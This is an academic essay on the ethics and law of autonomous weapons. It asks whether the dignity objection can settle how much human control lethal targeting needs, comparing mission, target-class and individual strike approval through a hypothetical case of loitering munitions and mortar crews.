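# Whether human dignity can fix how much human involvement lethal targeting requires

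## The dignity objection and the call for human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that countries already develop and use such weapons. Many people object that killing someone on a machine's decision violates that person's dignity. Many of them conclude that weapons must stay under meaningful human control, which means that humans must keep a sufficient, and not merely nominal, role in decisions to use force. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers often present the objection and the standard together, as if the standard followed from the objection. Whether we can also work out from dignity how much human involvement is sufficient depends on what exactly the objection is.

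### Autonomous weapons and the loop

Official definitions of autonomous weapons differ in detail, but they share the idea of a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey compared several in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). The US Department of Defense counts weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross looks for autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a definition covering a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. The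 lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), pointed out that the scope of this definition depends heavily on the word "capable". Read literally, it could include sensors and data links that merely might contribute to a strike.

In 2014, Human Rights Watch instead defined autonomous weapons as ones that would identify and fire on targets without meaningful human control. Because the standard is part of this definition, an autonomous weapon under meaningful human control is a contradiction in terms, and nobody can ask how much control over such a weapon would be enough, a question the plainer definition leaves open.

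It also assumes nothing about minds. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) counts purely mechanical systems as autonomous weapons if they select and engage targets by themselves, and he insists that even AI-enabled weapons execute processes and do not, strictly speaking, decide anything. "A machine's decision" is shorthand for the system's processing, rather than a person's choice at the time, determining whom or what the weapon hits.

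Military writers describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to striking it. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot strike until a human approves, on the loop if it can strike by itself but a human can override it, and off the loop if no human can intervene after launch.

The Reaper, a remotely piloted drone that British forces flew over Afghanistan, has humans in the loop. The British government told Parliament in 2012 that every use of the drone's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew, according to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on UK policy by Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons control. The Phalanx, a gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, has a human on the loop when it detects, tracks and fires automatically, because a sailor watches and can stop it. The SMArt 155, an artillery shell, has humans off the loop.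 It releases submunitions over an area, each of which scans the ground for an armoured vehicle and fires at what it finds, and the gunners cannot call the shell back after firing it. On the definition above, the Phalanx in automatic mode and the SMArt 155 are autonomous weapons and the Reaper is not.

These labels record only whether a human can step in. Wood notes that an operator may have to press a button before every release and still not understand the situation or the machine well enough to have real control.

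### "Can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

The simplest dignity objection is that killing people on a machine's decision wrongs them, even if the machine hits only lawful targets. Sharkey quotes a typical reason for this view from Bonnie Docherty, who wrote for Human Rights Watch in 2014 that an inanimate machine cannot respect the value of a life or understand what its loss means, so letting it determine when to take a life degrades human dignity.

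The last part of the claim, about lawful targets, matters most. Suppose an enemy soldier is in a trench, armed and not surrendering, so the laws of war allow his enemies to kill him. In one case a rifleman shoots him, and in another an autonomous drone does, at the same moment and with the same wound. No civilian is harmed in either case. According to the dignity objection, the people who sent the drone wronged the soldier, but the rifleman did not. The wrong must lie in how the killing came about, since the death is the same in both cases and nobody made a mistake. Defenders of the objection variously say that the drone's users treated the soldier as a thing, denied him a human decision in his own case, or removed any chance of mercy. These explanations may not require the same amount of human involvement.

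Most criticism of autonomous weapons is not based on dignity. Christof Heyns distinguishes the two kinds of objection most clearly in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. Heyns was a South African human rights lawyer who, as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, had asked states in 2013 for national moratoria on developing and using these weapons. He asked two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

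The question "Can they do it?" is about results. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and they forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage (the proportionality rule). Because humans fall well short of perfect compliance, Heyns does not demand it of machines. He imagines a kind of Turing test in which experts try to tell the outcomes of machine targeting from those of human targeting. Machines can do it if they consistently match or beat humans. He doubts that they will soon be able to judge proportionality, because commanders apply it using notions such as common sense and good faith, which are hard to program. He expects machines to do better at other tasks. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once, whereas a ground robot could move closer and fire only if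 fired upon.

Heyns discusses accountability under the same heading in his article. Machines will still make some errors, and he reads the right to life as including a right to have somebody answer for an unlawful killing. Jailing a robot would be futile, so he argues that there may be nobody to hold responsible if no human has enough control to take the blame.

Worries about accuracy and accountability are serious, but they depend on how technology and law develop. Better sensors might prevent some errors, and legislators might find a way to assign liability for the rest. A critic who had only these worries would then have no principled reason to keep a human involved. On this approach, as Heyns observes, human control is a means to accurate targeting and legal responsibility, and progress may make it unnecessary.

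Heyns would prohibit fully autonomous weapons even if they clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives. He holds this view despite calling human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and acknowledging that the gains from better technology could be significant. Anyone who agrees with him has to accept that, in such a world, some civilians will die whom machines would have spared. But dignity attracts people who want a lasting rule because it would remain a reason for human control however much the machines improved. Accuracy cannot provide such a reason, and accountability probably cannot either.

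Some other objections fit neither question very well. One, which Sharkey puts in a separate class, is the fear that governments will go to war more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers. That fear may be a good reason for a ban, but it has nothing to do with whether the machine wrongs the person it kills.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a paper of April 2013, and Wood credits the coinage to Richard Moyes, the organisation's managing partner. Article 36 was responding to a tension in British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would always remain under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry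 said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and thought this would be entirely legal provided the system correctly applied the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

Both statements can be true if "human control" means very little. Article 36 recognised this, remarking that nobody envisaged a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human who set certain parameters of its mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". The full demand was for "meaningful" human control "over individual attacks", and both qualifiers were there to exclude the minimal reading.

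The paper listed three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. In a later briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

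This is more specific than the slogan suggests, but it leaves open how much information is adequate and where one attack ends and the next begins. The second question matters a great deal because an "individual attack" is not the same as a single shot. Article 36 allowed that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a system undertakes multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target and its surroundings. By November, the organisation was asking diplomats at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), written for talks under the UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon.

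The phrase "meaningful human control" then spread without a settled meaning. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, acknowledged that different actors used it in different ways. Many of them dropped the ending, "over individual attacks", which added to the confusion. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed that without those words the object of control is unclear: it might be the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. For example, a general who can switch a system off controls the system but may know nothing of any attack it makes. The UN expert group has since preferred "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states had come to find the older phrase too political, and he does not think the underlying idea has changed.

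Article 36 first based its case for human control on the nature of law rather than on dignity. In 2013 it argued that a rule such as proportionality contains no formula for the point at which civilian harm outweighs military advantage, so people have to judge, and that the rule has force because they are free to break it and choose to comply. On this view, handing such judgements to software would change what the law is. Someone could accept this argument without believing that a soldier targeted by software suffers any special wrong.

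The appeal to dignity came from a related literature, which Sharkey traces. In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro listed dignity, along with morality, justice and law, among the things we must preserve by refusing to let an automated system decide to take a human life. A year later Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argued that anyone who lets a programmed machine "decide" on a killing gives up the idea of human dignity altogether, because doing so treats a rational being as an object. Docherty and Heyns later appealed to dignity too. Campaigners meanwhile made much the same moral point without using the word. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, said that giving a machine the power to decide who lives or dies crosses "a fundamental moral line", and called on the government to require meaningful human control over every individual attack. IBTimes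 UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reported both remarks together.

Heyns explicitly linked dignity to human control, arguing that fully autonomous weapons violate the rights to life and dignity and that weapons under meaningful human control do not. If the wrong is that a machine decides, having a human decide would seem to remedy it. But this reasoning does not support Nash's standard of "every individual attack" without some account of what deciding to kill a person involves. The argument also risks being circular. If control is meaningful when it is enough to respect dignity, and a killing respects dignity when the control was meaningful, neither statement helps a commander work out whether to approve each strike individually.

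### What the human must decide about, and when

Almost every weapon has some human decision behind it. Before a SMArt 155 submunition destroys a vehicle, engineers have chosen which sensor readings will count as a vehicle, an officer has picked an area and a time, and a gun crew has fired. None of them picked that vehicle, let alone the people inside it. It seems wrong to say that nobody decided to kill those people, and nearly as wrong to say that the officer decided it in the way a sniper does.

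Heyns himself gives cases that suggest different conclusions. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon only into terrain where there are no civilians, he says, the commander has already made the decision about distinction, in the "wider loop". If a weapon uses facial recognition to find a particular man, the programmer who entered the face has identified the target, and Heyns doubts that this is full machine autonomy, at least if not too much time passes before the attack. This second case is a strange one for the dignity objection, because the programmer may be off the loop from the moment of launch, and yet a human being chose this very person to die. A drone crew, by contrast, might approve a strike on a truck without knowing who is in it. They are in the loop and they choose the moment, but they have made no decision about any of the passengers as individuals.

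So all these cases satisfy "a human must decide" on one reading, but most fail it on another. To be usable, the requirement must specify what the human decides about (the mission, the kind of target or each strike) and how close to the use of force the decision must come. The definition of an autonomous weapon cannot settle this, because "without further human intervention" concerns only what happens after activation. Agreeing on the words "meaningful human control" does not settle it either, because people interpret them differently. Wood believes that limits set in advance can give people meaningful control even over a weapon they cannot recall, while Article 36 denies that setting the parameters of a mission is enough.

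In November 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). This makes the question practical, because the drafters will have to specify what a human must decide and when, or find wording that lets each government decide for itself.

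## Approving a mission, a class of targets or a single strike

Three levels of human approval differ in how much of a killing they leave to the weapon. Under mission approval, a human sets the aim, area and time, and the system selects both the kinds of target and the individual targets to strike. Under target-class approval, a human also specifies the kind of target, and the system finds and strikes whatever fits. Under individual approval, a human approves each strike on a target already located. A weapon that must wait for individual approval is not autonomous, so anyone who thinks dignity requires individual approval is in effect calling for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people.

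Lawyers usually picture autonomous weapons working under target-class approval. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports a widespread assumption that the systems match sensor data against a description supplied by their operators, rather than defining their own sets of targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls this description a "target profile". Examples in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) include the shape of a type of military vehicle, its heat or radar signature, and its speed and direction. Under mission approval, the system also has to work out what kinds of thing are worth striking.

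### Twelve munitions and thirty-six soldiers

Suppose enemy mortars are shelling a river crossing from somewhere in 20 square kilometres of farmland. Each mortar has a crew of three. A commander has twelve loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, then dive into it and explode. They can search the farmland for two hours. To separate the dignity objection from worries about accuracy, suppose also that all the civilians have left, that the munitions never mistake anything else for a mortar crew, and that none of the soldiers is wounded or trying to surrender. If each munition kills a different crew, 36 people die.

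Under mission approval, the commander orders the system to stop the shelling from that rectangle within two hours. The system could do this by striking the mortar crews, the trucks that bring their shells or the spotters who correct their fire. Suppose it strikes the crews, so that the same soldiers die as in the other versions of the case. When the commander gives the order, she knows why people may die, roughly where and by when, but not that they will be mortar crews.

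Under target-class approval, she adds a description of the target, such as a recently fired mortar with soldiers beside it. She now knows what kind of soldier she is sending the munitions to kill, but not how many crews there are, which fields they are in or when each of them will die. The ICRC regards it as typical of autonomous weapons that the user cannot determine in advance whom or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

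Under individual approval, a munition that finds a match sends back pictures and keeps circling. An operator sees a pit under a camouflage net, with two men handling shells and a third sitting against the wall. She can approve the strike or send the munition to search elsewhere. She knows where the men are, what they are doing and that they will die if she approves, though she does not know their names.

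Under mission approval or target-class approval, one decision covers up to 36 deaths. Individual approval takes up to twelve approvals, plus any refusals, but each approval covers three people, so the operator still does not decide about each person separately. She may think that the man sitting against the wall poses no threat at the moment, but she cannot spare him and kill the other two, because the warhead kills everyone in the pit. Deciding separately about each soldier would take 36 decisions and a different weapon, perhaps a rifle. Autonomy does not cause this limit, since a gunner who shells the same pit by hand cannot choose among the three either.

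The line between mission approval and target-class approval is less sharp than these examples suggest. "Stop the shelling" leaves the kind of target open, but "destroy every mortar in the rectangle" includes both an aim and a target class. A class can also be very wide. A commander who specifies "enemy forces" has named a kind of target, but the system could still strike almost anything it could have struck under mission approval. Moyes (2019), in *Target profiles*, proposed the profiles as a basis for international rules because they let people ask concrete questions about boundaries. One such question is how wide a description can be before the commander can no longer infer much from it about who will die.

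### "Whoever fits the description" and "that man"

Suppose a teacher announces in September that she will fail anyone whose essay is late. She has decided to fail whoever fits that description, but she has not decided to fail Tom, even if his essay turns out to be late. Deciding in December to fail Tom, with his essay in front of her, is a different act because she has to make up her mind about him, though her reason may be the same. Philosophers call the September intention *de dicto* (about what is said) and the December one *de re* (about the thing itself).

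A commander who approves a class of targets is in the teacher's position in September. She intends to kill whoever fits the description of a mortar crew. Suppose a fresh crew relieves a tired one halfway through the two hours, and a munition then hits the pit and kills them. Her order has succeeded just as well as if the tired crew had died. But suppose instead that an operator has approved a strike on the tired crew, and the fresh crew takes over while the munition is diving. The strike then kills soldiers the operator never considered. She may not regret it, since she would probably have approved their deaths too, but she did not approve them.

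The difference lies between approving a class of targets and approving an individual target, because moving from a mission to a class only makes the description more specific. The commander can keep adding details, such as the calibre of the mortar, the uniform of its crew or a shot fired within the last ten minutes, but she still has only a description, which may fit twelve crews, one or none. Somebody has to locate particular soldiers before anyone can make a decision about them as individuals.

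Sari finds the same division in the term "target selection", which lawyers use in most definitions of autonomous weapons. The term may cover both the operator's choice of a category and the system's discovery of something in that category, or only the discovery. The commander helped to select the crew in the pit in the wider sense, but in the narrower sense the system selected it alone. A general who says humans selected the targets and a campaigner who says a machine did could therefore both be describing the same launch correctly.

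Deciding to kill "that man" does not require knowing who he is. Maya Brehm, writing for Article 36 in 2019, discussed "signature strikes", in which drone crews attack groups of unidentified men who show characteristics that the attackers associate with terrorism. These strikes count as individual approval because humans intervene before and during every use of force, although critics think the descriptions used to select targets are far too crude. The crews intend to kill the particular men on the screen, and the description is their reason. A commander who approves a target class has only the description in mind.

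This affects what a human can refuse. Brehm points out that people deciding on an attack may spare someone even if he fits the description of a valid target. An operator can make that choice for each pit, but a commander who has released munitions against targets fitting a description can no longer make an exception for a crew she has never seen, unless she is watching and can call a munition off.

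Approving an individual strike and intending to kill particular people usually go together, but not always. In Heyns's facial-recognition case, a human picks out one man long before the strike and nobody approves the strike itself. The US military's category of "semi-autonomous" weapons provides a more ordinary example. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, quotes the Pentagon's definition, under which these weapons engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. Suppose a reconnaissance drone films four three-person mortar crews in an orchard, and the commander sends four munitions at them, each of which locates a pit on its own. She intends to kill those twelve soldiers but approves no single strike.

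Individual approval can also work just like target-class approval for a person the operator has not seen. If the third man in the pit is asleep under a tarpaulin, the operator who approves the strike does not know that he exists. She intends to kill the two men she can see and, at most, whoever else happens to be there.

### What counts as one attack

If each munition's dive on a pit counted as a separate attack, human control "over individual attacks" would mean approving each strike individually. The laws of war leave open whether it does. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition does not specify how to count attacks.

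The ICRC's 1987 commentary, the standard guide to the treaty, encourages a broad reading of "attack". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed it in a 2005 judgment, which the Case Matrix Network reproduces. The judges understood an attack as a "combat action", meaning the use of armed force to carry out a military operation. Wood cites the commentary for the view that an attack can be a concerted effort larger than a single strike. According to Brehm, most commentators accept that one attack can involve several weapons and several targets.

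So the commander's two-hour operation might be a single attack in the legal sense. If it is, she could approve the target class, launch all twelve munitions and truthfully report that a human had controlled each attack, because legally there was only one. Article 36 (2016) warned that construing "an attack" more and more broadly could dilute human legal judgment until it means nothing. How much human control the organisation's own formula requires therefore depends on how "an attack" is defined.

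The lawyer Jonathan Kwik has tried to supply such a definition. The Asser Institute (2024), where he works, summarised his proposal using an example. At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock she uses it again, against four tanks guarding the main routes of a city, and it fires six shots. She has launched thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, or eight if all the shots at a single target count as one. Kwik also considers treating bursts of fire at a small group, or all fire at targets that share some characteristic, as one attack.

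His own answer is five, because he groups shots by how close together they are in time and space. The summary doesn't include a breakdown, but presumably the platoon at noon counts as one attack and the four tanks on separate roads as four.

The number of attacks in the mortar case also depends on what counts as an attack. Suppose four of the twelve crews are in the orchard, three are in a ditch and the other five are scattered across the fields. If each strike is an attack, the commander launches twelve. If the strikes on the orchard count as one attack and those on the ditch as another, she launches seven. If all the strikes on mortar crews count as a single attack, she launches one. "Control over each attack" would then require twelve human decisions, seven or one, without any change in what happens to the soldiers. Kwik prefers a middle course, since counting each shot could make autonomous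 weapons unusable and counting each activation would permit a great deal of autonomous activity. But he is balancing humanitarian interests against military ones, and does not claim that seven decisions would respect the crews' dignity and one would not.

Wood concludes that campaigners should stop requiring human control over each individual attack. Some ordinary weapons scatter several warheads over separate targets, and the people who fire them cannot foresee the exact conditions at each point of impact. If each warhead counts as a separate attack, these weapons would fail the requirement too. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he also argues that attacks are acts and only agents can act, so an autonomous weapon cannot attack anybody after launch and the only attacker is the human who deploys it.

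This second argument correctly identifies who is attacking, but it does not establish how many attacks there are. A commander who sends bombers to two distant airfields with one order could well have launched two attacks. Similarly, the fact that only one commander attacks the mortar crews does not mean that she attacks them all in a single attack.

### Noel Sharkey's scale

Engineers who study how people supervise machines have long ranked forms of control by how much the machine does. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, adapted their rankings into five levels. He presented them to diplomats in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). Two Italian members of ICRAC, the lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher Tamburrini, later revised levels 4 and 5 in *What Makes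 Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*. The table applies their version to the mortar crews.

| Level | Division of labour in Amoroso and Tamburrini's version | The mortar case | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | The operator searches the fields through the munition's camera, finds a crew and sends the munition in | Individual |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them | Four crews appear on a screen and the operator picks two | Individual |
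| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | The munition sends a picture of one pit and waits for a yes | Individual |
| 4 | A program selects and engages targets, and a human supervises and can abort | The munition dives unless the operator stops it | Target-class or mission |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets, following goals that humans set beforehand | The munitions search and strike for two hours without supervision | Target-class or mission |

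The scale distinguishes several ways of approving a single strike, but does not distinguish approving a class of targets from approving a mission. At levels 1, 2 and 3, a human approves each strike, but the levels differ in how much of the searching and choosing she does first. Noel Sharkey considers level 1 ideal, would accept level 2 if the human really deliberates, and rejects level 3 because people tend to accept whatever a computer proposes. A record showing that a human approved every strike would therefore not be enough to satisfy him.

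In Noel Sharkey's version of level 4, a human has only a restricted time to veto the strike, which he finds unacceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention no time limit and would allow level 4 for some defensive weapons, under rules that vary with the use. Sharkey described level 5 as a program attacking "without human involvement", but they changed the description to mention the mission goals that humans define at the planning or activation stage. Their wording is fairer to the commander, who has given an order. But level 5 still groups an order to stop the shelling with an order to strike only mortar crews.

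Level 3 is normally the last level at which anyone intends to kill particular soldiers. At that level, the crew in the pit is attacked only if somebody approves the strike, whereas at level 4 the strike goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it. An operator watching twelve video feeds at level 4 might let a strike proceed because she considered that crew and judged the strike right, or because she was looking at another screen. The crew dies either way, but only in the first case has anyone decided to kill them.

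### Time, area, description and the power to cancel

A commander can vary at least four things separately: how long the weapon searches, how large an area it covers, what target description it matches, and whether anyone can cancel a strike. Numbered levels of human control can obscure this because they suggest a single scale from less control to more.

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, combines a narrow target description with a lot of time and space. It takes off from a ground vehicle, patrols a wide area for hours and destroys enemy radars when they emit. Saxon observes that the last human decision is to launch it, rather than a judgment about a target. The manufacturer told him in 2015 that there is always a "man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquire targets, although its promotional material described Harpy as detecting and destroying radars autonomously. An anti-tank mine, by contrast,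 covers only a few square metres, but it may do so for years and it responds to a very crude target description. It is hard to say which of the two cases leaves more to the weapon.

Limits on where and when a weapon is used can also make up for a loose target description. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that detects vehicles with millimetric-wave radar, as the Brimstone missile does, and also listens for powerful engines. It can tell a tank from a car, but perhaps not from heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or release it only at night, when the farmers have gone home but the tanks are still in the field. Either limit would give the commander better grounds for expecting that only tanks will fit the description, even though the description itself hasn't changed.

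Two possible orders in the mortar case show why orders cannot all be ranked by how much human control they involve. The original order lets the munitions search 20 square kilometres for two hours (40 square-kilometre-hours) but strike only mortar crews. The other order lets them search 2 square kilometres for ten minutes (a third of one square-kilometre-hour) but strike any armed enemy soldier. By this rough measure, the second order allows 1/120 as much searching, but it also lets the munitions kill cooks, drivers and sentries whom they could not strike under the original order. One order clearly involves more human control than another only if it is at least as tight in every respect and tighter in some, so neither of these orders clearly involves more control than the other.

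The ICRC thinks users must assess in advance every strike a weapon might make, throughout the area and for the whole time it is active. In its view, they can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. It therefore asks for separate limits on the type of target, on the duration, scale and area of the operation, and on the situations of use, and for supervision that lets humans step in. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry especially about loitering, because the conditions that justified a launch may change quickly while the weapon is still in the air.

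Whether a person can cancel an attack does not depend on the level at which it was approved. A commander might be able to recall munitions she launched on a mission order, while an operator who approved a single strike might be unable to stop it if the targeted soldier raises his hands as the munition dives. Noel Sharkey lists a means of quickly suspending or aborting an attack as a condition of meaningful control, separate from time for deliberation.

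A weapon may also move between levels. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya appeared to describe the Kargu-2, a loitering munition made by the company STM, as a lethal autonomous weapon that had attacked militias without human supervision. STM replied that an operator fully performs its missions. According to the ICRC (2023), however, the company had advertised it in very different terms, including autonomy, before the panel's report came out. Knowing a drone's model is therefore not enough to know who or what chose its target, because that depends on how the unit used it that day.

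Approving an individual strike rather than a class of targets does not always make a human more likely to have seen the people who die. Suppose an operator studies a mortar pit and approves a strike on its crew, but the munition arrives almost two hours later. By then the crew may have changed, and the strike may kill three soldiers she has never seen. Now suppose a commander watches a mortar crew in an orchard and, a few seconds later, releases a munition that can search only that orchard for mortar crews, for half a minute. Nobody approves the individual strike, but it almost certainly kills the soldiers she was watching.

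## Dignity as being treated as a person and not a thing

A commander who releases munitions against whoever fits the description of a mortar crew has no particular soldier in mind. Critics often say that soldiers killed this way die as things and not as persons. Germany told a UN meeting in 2014 that even in war "human beings cannot be made simple objects of machine action", as Lim (2019) reports in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argue from the same idea. The philosopher Robert Sparrow starts instead from the relation between killer and victim, and asks whether the officer who launches the weapon can establish that relation.

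### The object argument

Johnson and Axinn's argument of 2013 takes up two sentences, which Ariadna Pop (2018) quotes on the ICRC's blog. Machines sometimes kill people by accident, they note, but programming a drone to kill a human treats a rational being "as if it were merely an object". With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Human beings are rational, and therefore have dignity.
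2. It is wrong to treat a being with dignity merely as an object.
3. Anyone who programs a machine to kill a person treats that person merely as an object.
4. So it is wrong to program a machine to kill a person.

The first two premises come from Immanuel Kant. He held that human beings can recognise universal moral principles and act on them, and that this capacity, which he called autonomy, gives them a worth that nothing else can replace. Autonomous weapons are not autonomous in this sense. The second premise must not forbid all killing, or the rifleman at the trench would wrong the soldier as much as the drone's users do. The argument therefore depends on the third premise to distinguish the two cases.

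The contrast with accidents gives that premise little support. A drone strike is deliberate, unlike a factory robot crushing a worker, but a gunner who shells a mortar pit also uses a machine to kill deliberately. Lim objects that merely asserting that machines kill disrespectfully begs the question, and he looks for a reason in Johnson and Axinn's article. They argue that values come from sacrifice, that a robot is not aware of sacrificing anything, and that without emotions it cannot realise how terrible it is to kill the wrong person. Lim turns this into the more exact premise that an autonomous weapon is a combatant without emotions and that such a combatant kills disrespectfully.

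Lim then rejects this premise. Soldiers in battle seldom have the time or composure to feel the gravity of what they are doing, so if the premise were true, much human killing would be wrong too. Emotions also cause deaths. Lim cites an American helicopter gunner in Iraq who, in July 2007, mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people. This example is weaker than it looks, because it concerns accuracy. The gunner's emotions may explain his mistake, but that doesn't make an emotionless killing any more respectful.

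Another of Lim's objections is a more serious problem for the case for human control. Creatures with very different brains can feel pain, so he sees no reason in principle why machines could not have emotions. If he is right, a future munition could meet Johnson and Axinn's condition by itself, and no human would need to approve its attacks.

In the mortar case, the human involvement that the object argument requires depends on who or what turns the soldiers into objects. If the problem is that software determines which people die, mission approval and target-class approval are not enough, but individual approval is. The order to strike the four filmed crews in the orchard also meets the requirement, because the commander chose those soldiers herself.

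But a munition has no attitudes, so the third premise must be about the people who program it. Whether they treat the soldiers as objects seems to depend on how they think about them. A commander might ask herself whether it is permissible to kill the men firing those mortars, look for another way to protect the crossing, find none and approve the target class. An operator might approve twelve pictures as fast as they appear on her screen. If either of them treats the soldiers as mere objects, it is the operator, even though she approved each target individually. The third premise is therefore plausible for some killings by machine but not all.

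### Sparrow on the officer who launches the weapon

In "War and Massacre" (1972), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the limits on killing in war rest on absolute principles and not just on consequences. He held that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject" and show an attitude to him "rather than just to the situation". *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) describes this as maintaining an interpersonal relationship with the enemy. This relationship has to be compatible with killing, or Nagel's principle would forbid war. An attacker maintains it by acknowledging what makes the other person a combatant and granting that he might have had a right not to be attacked.

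Sparrow needs an argument of this kind because he expects machines to distinguish military from civilian targets reliably in some restricted settings. One of his examples is fire against enemy artillery, which is close to the case of the mortar crews.

He first concludes that the relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, and that in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die. Lim takes this to be the argument and replies that soldiers in combat seldom form the relevant intentions either, and that machines might one day have genuine intentions.

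But Sparrow himself questions this argument. It treats the robot as the killer, he says, but we might equally well think of the robot as a tool that one person uses to try to kill another. The relationship would then be between the officer who authorises the launch and the people that officer intends to kill. Sparrow does not think it matters that the officer cannot identify them. Someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know who is there, and when someone lays a mine, there may not yet be any fact about who will step on it. If a relationship with those victims is possible, Sparrow sees no clear reason why the officer who launches an autonomous weapon could not have one with the people it kills.

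However, the more advocates praise a weapon's capacity for complex decisions, the harder he finds it to believe that the weapon connects the killer to the victim directly enough. Some systems might have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to come between the officer's intention and the victim. But he thinks at least some of the weapons then being designed would probably have no agency and would simply transmit the intentions of those who command their use.

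For weapons of that sort, target-class approval can supply the relationship. A commander who orders strikes on recently fired mortars with soldiers beside them intends to kill those soldiers, whoever they are, for a reason that applies to them. Mission approval fits Nagel's principle less well. A commander who orders a system to "stop the shelling" is giving an instruction about a situation, and she may have no view on whether mortar crews, truck drivers or spotters should die. If the system picks the truck drivers, it is hard to say what attitude she has shown towards them.

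### Respect by convention

Sparrow allows that the relationship may exist but argues that it is one of disrespect. He compares killing by robot with mutilating a corpse, which is wrong because of what it expresses, even though the dead soldier doesn't suffer. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention and may change, but the duty to treat even dead enemies with respect is more fundamental. Sparrow thinks that, by present conventions, sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. His evidence is a 2013 opinion survey that found strong hostility to the idea.

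This changes the verdict on the commander, because launching the munitions now expresses contempt for the 36 soldiers, however carefully she writes the description. She could avoid that by having an operator approve each strike, since the munitions would then not be autonomous weapons. But this threshold depends entirely on public feeling. Sparrow admits in a note that people grew used to artillery and submarines. If the campaign for a ban fails, he says, they may grow used to autonomous weapons too, and his argument would then no longer hold. If states do ban the weapons, people might still come to object less as they get to know robots in civilian life, but he suspects that their outrage at robots killing humans would grow instead. General hostility to killer robots also doesn't show whether people would object as much to a munition that can search one orchard for half a minute.

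Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, see no real distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible, sending autonomous weapons to reduce civilian casualties would be consistent with respect. Their first point is a strong objection to the claim that no relationship exists, a claim Sparrow himself doubts. It is less effective against the appeal to convention, because conventions often treat similar things differently. For example, many people who eat pork would be appalled to eat a dog. But if the convention about robots is similarly arbitrary, it seems a poor basis for deciding what one soldier owes another.

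### How close the human author must stand

If the commander is the killer and the munition is her tool, these arguments may seem to require only that the killing have a human author, and to set no limit on how far removed that author may be from the victim. Suppose the commander wrote her description of a mortar crew a year ago, and munitions have been searching a border region for matches ever since. Or suppose a defence minister has approved a list of target classes, and munitions launch automatically whenever a sensor detects shelling. In both cases a human has decided what kind of people will die and why. Nothing in Nagel's principle, as Sparrow applies it, rules out a year's delay or a decision made in a ministry. The comparison with mines suggests that neither could be ruled out, although Sparrow allows that the comparison might also make people think worse of mines.

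Still, the principle requires slightly more than a person who caused the deaths. The engineer who taught the munition to recognise mortars helped to cause them, but need not have had any attitude to the soldiers near the crossing. A relation between persons requires someone who has the victims in mind, at least under a description that explains why they may be killed. This counts in favour of the order "strike the mortar crews", which describes the victims, over "stop the shelling", which does not. The principle does not determine whether a human must approve each target individually or only the class of targets.

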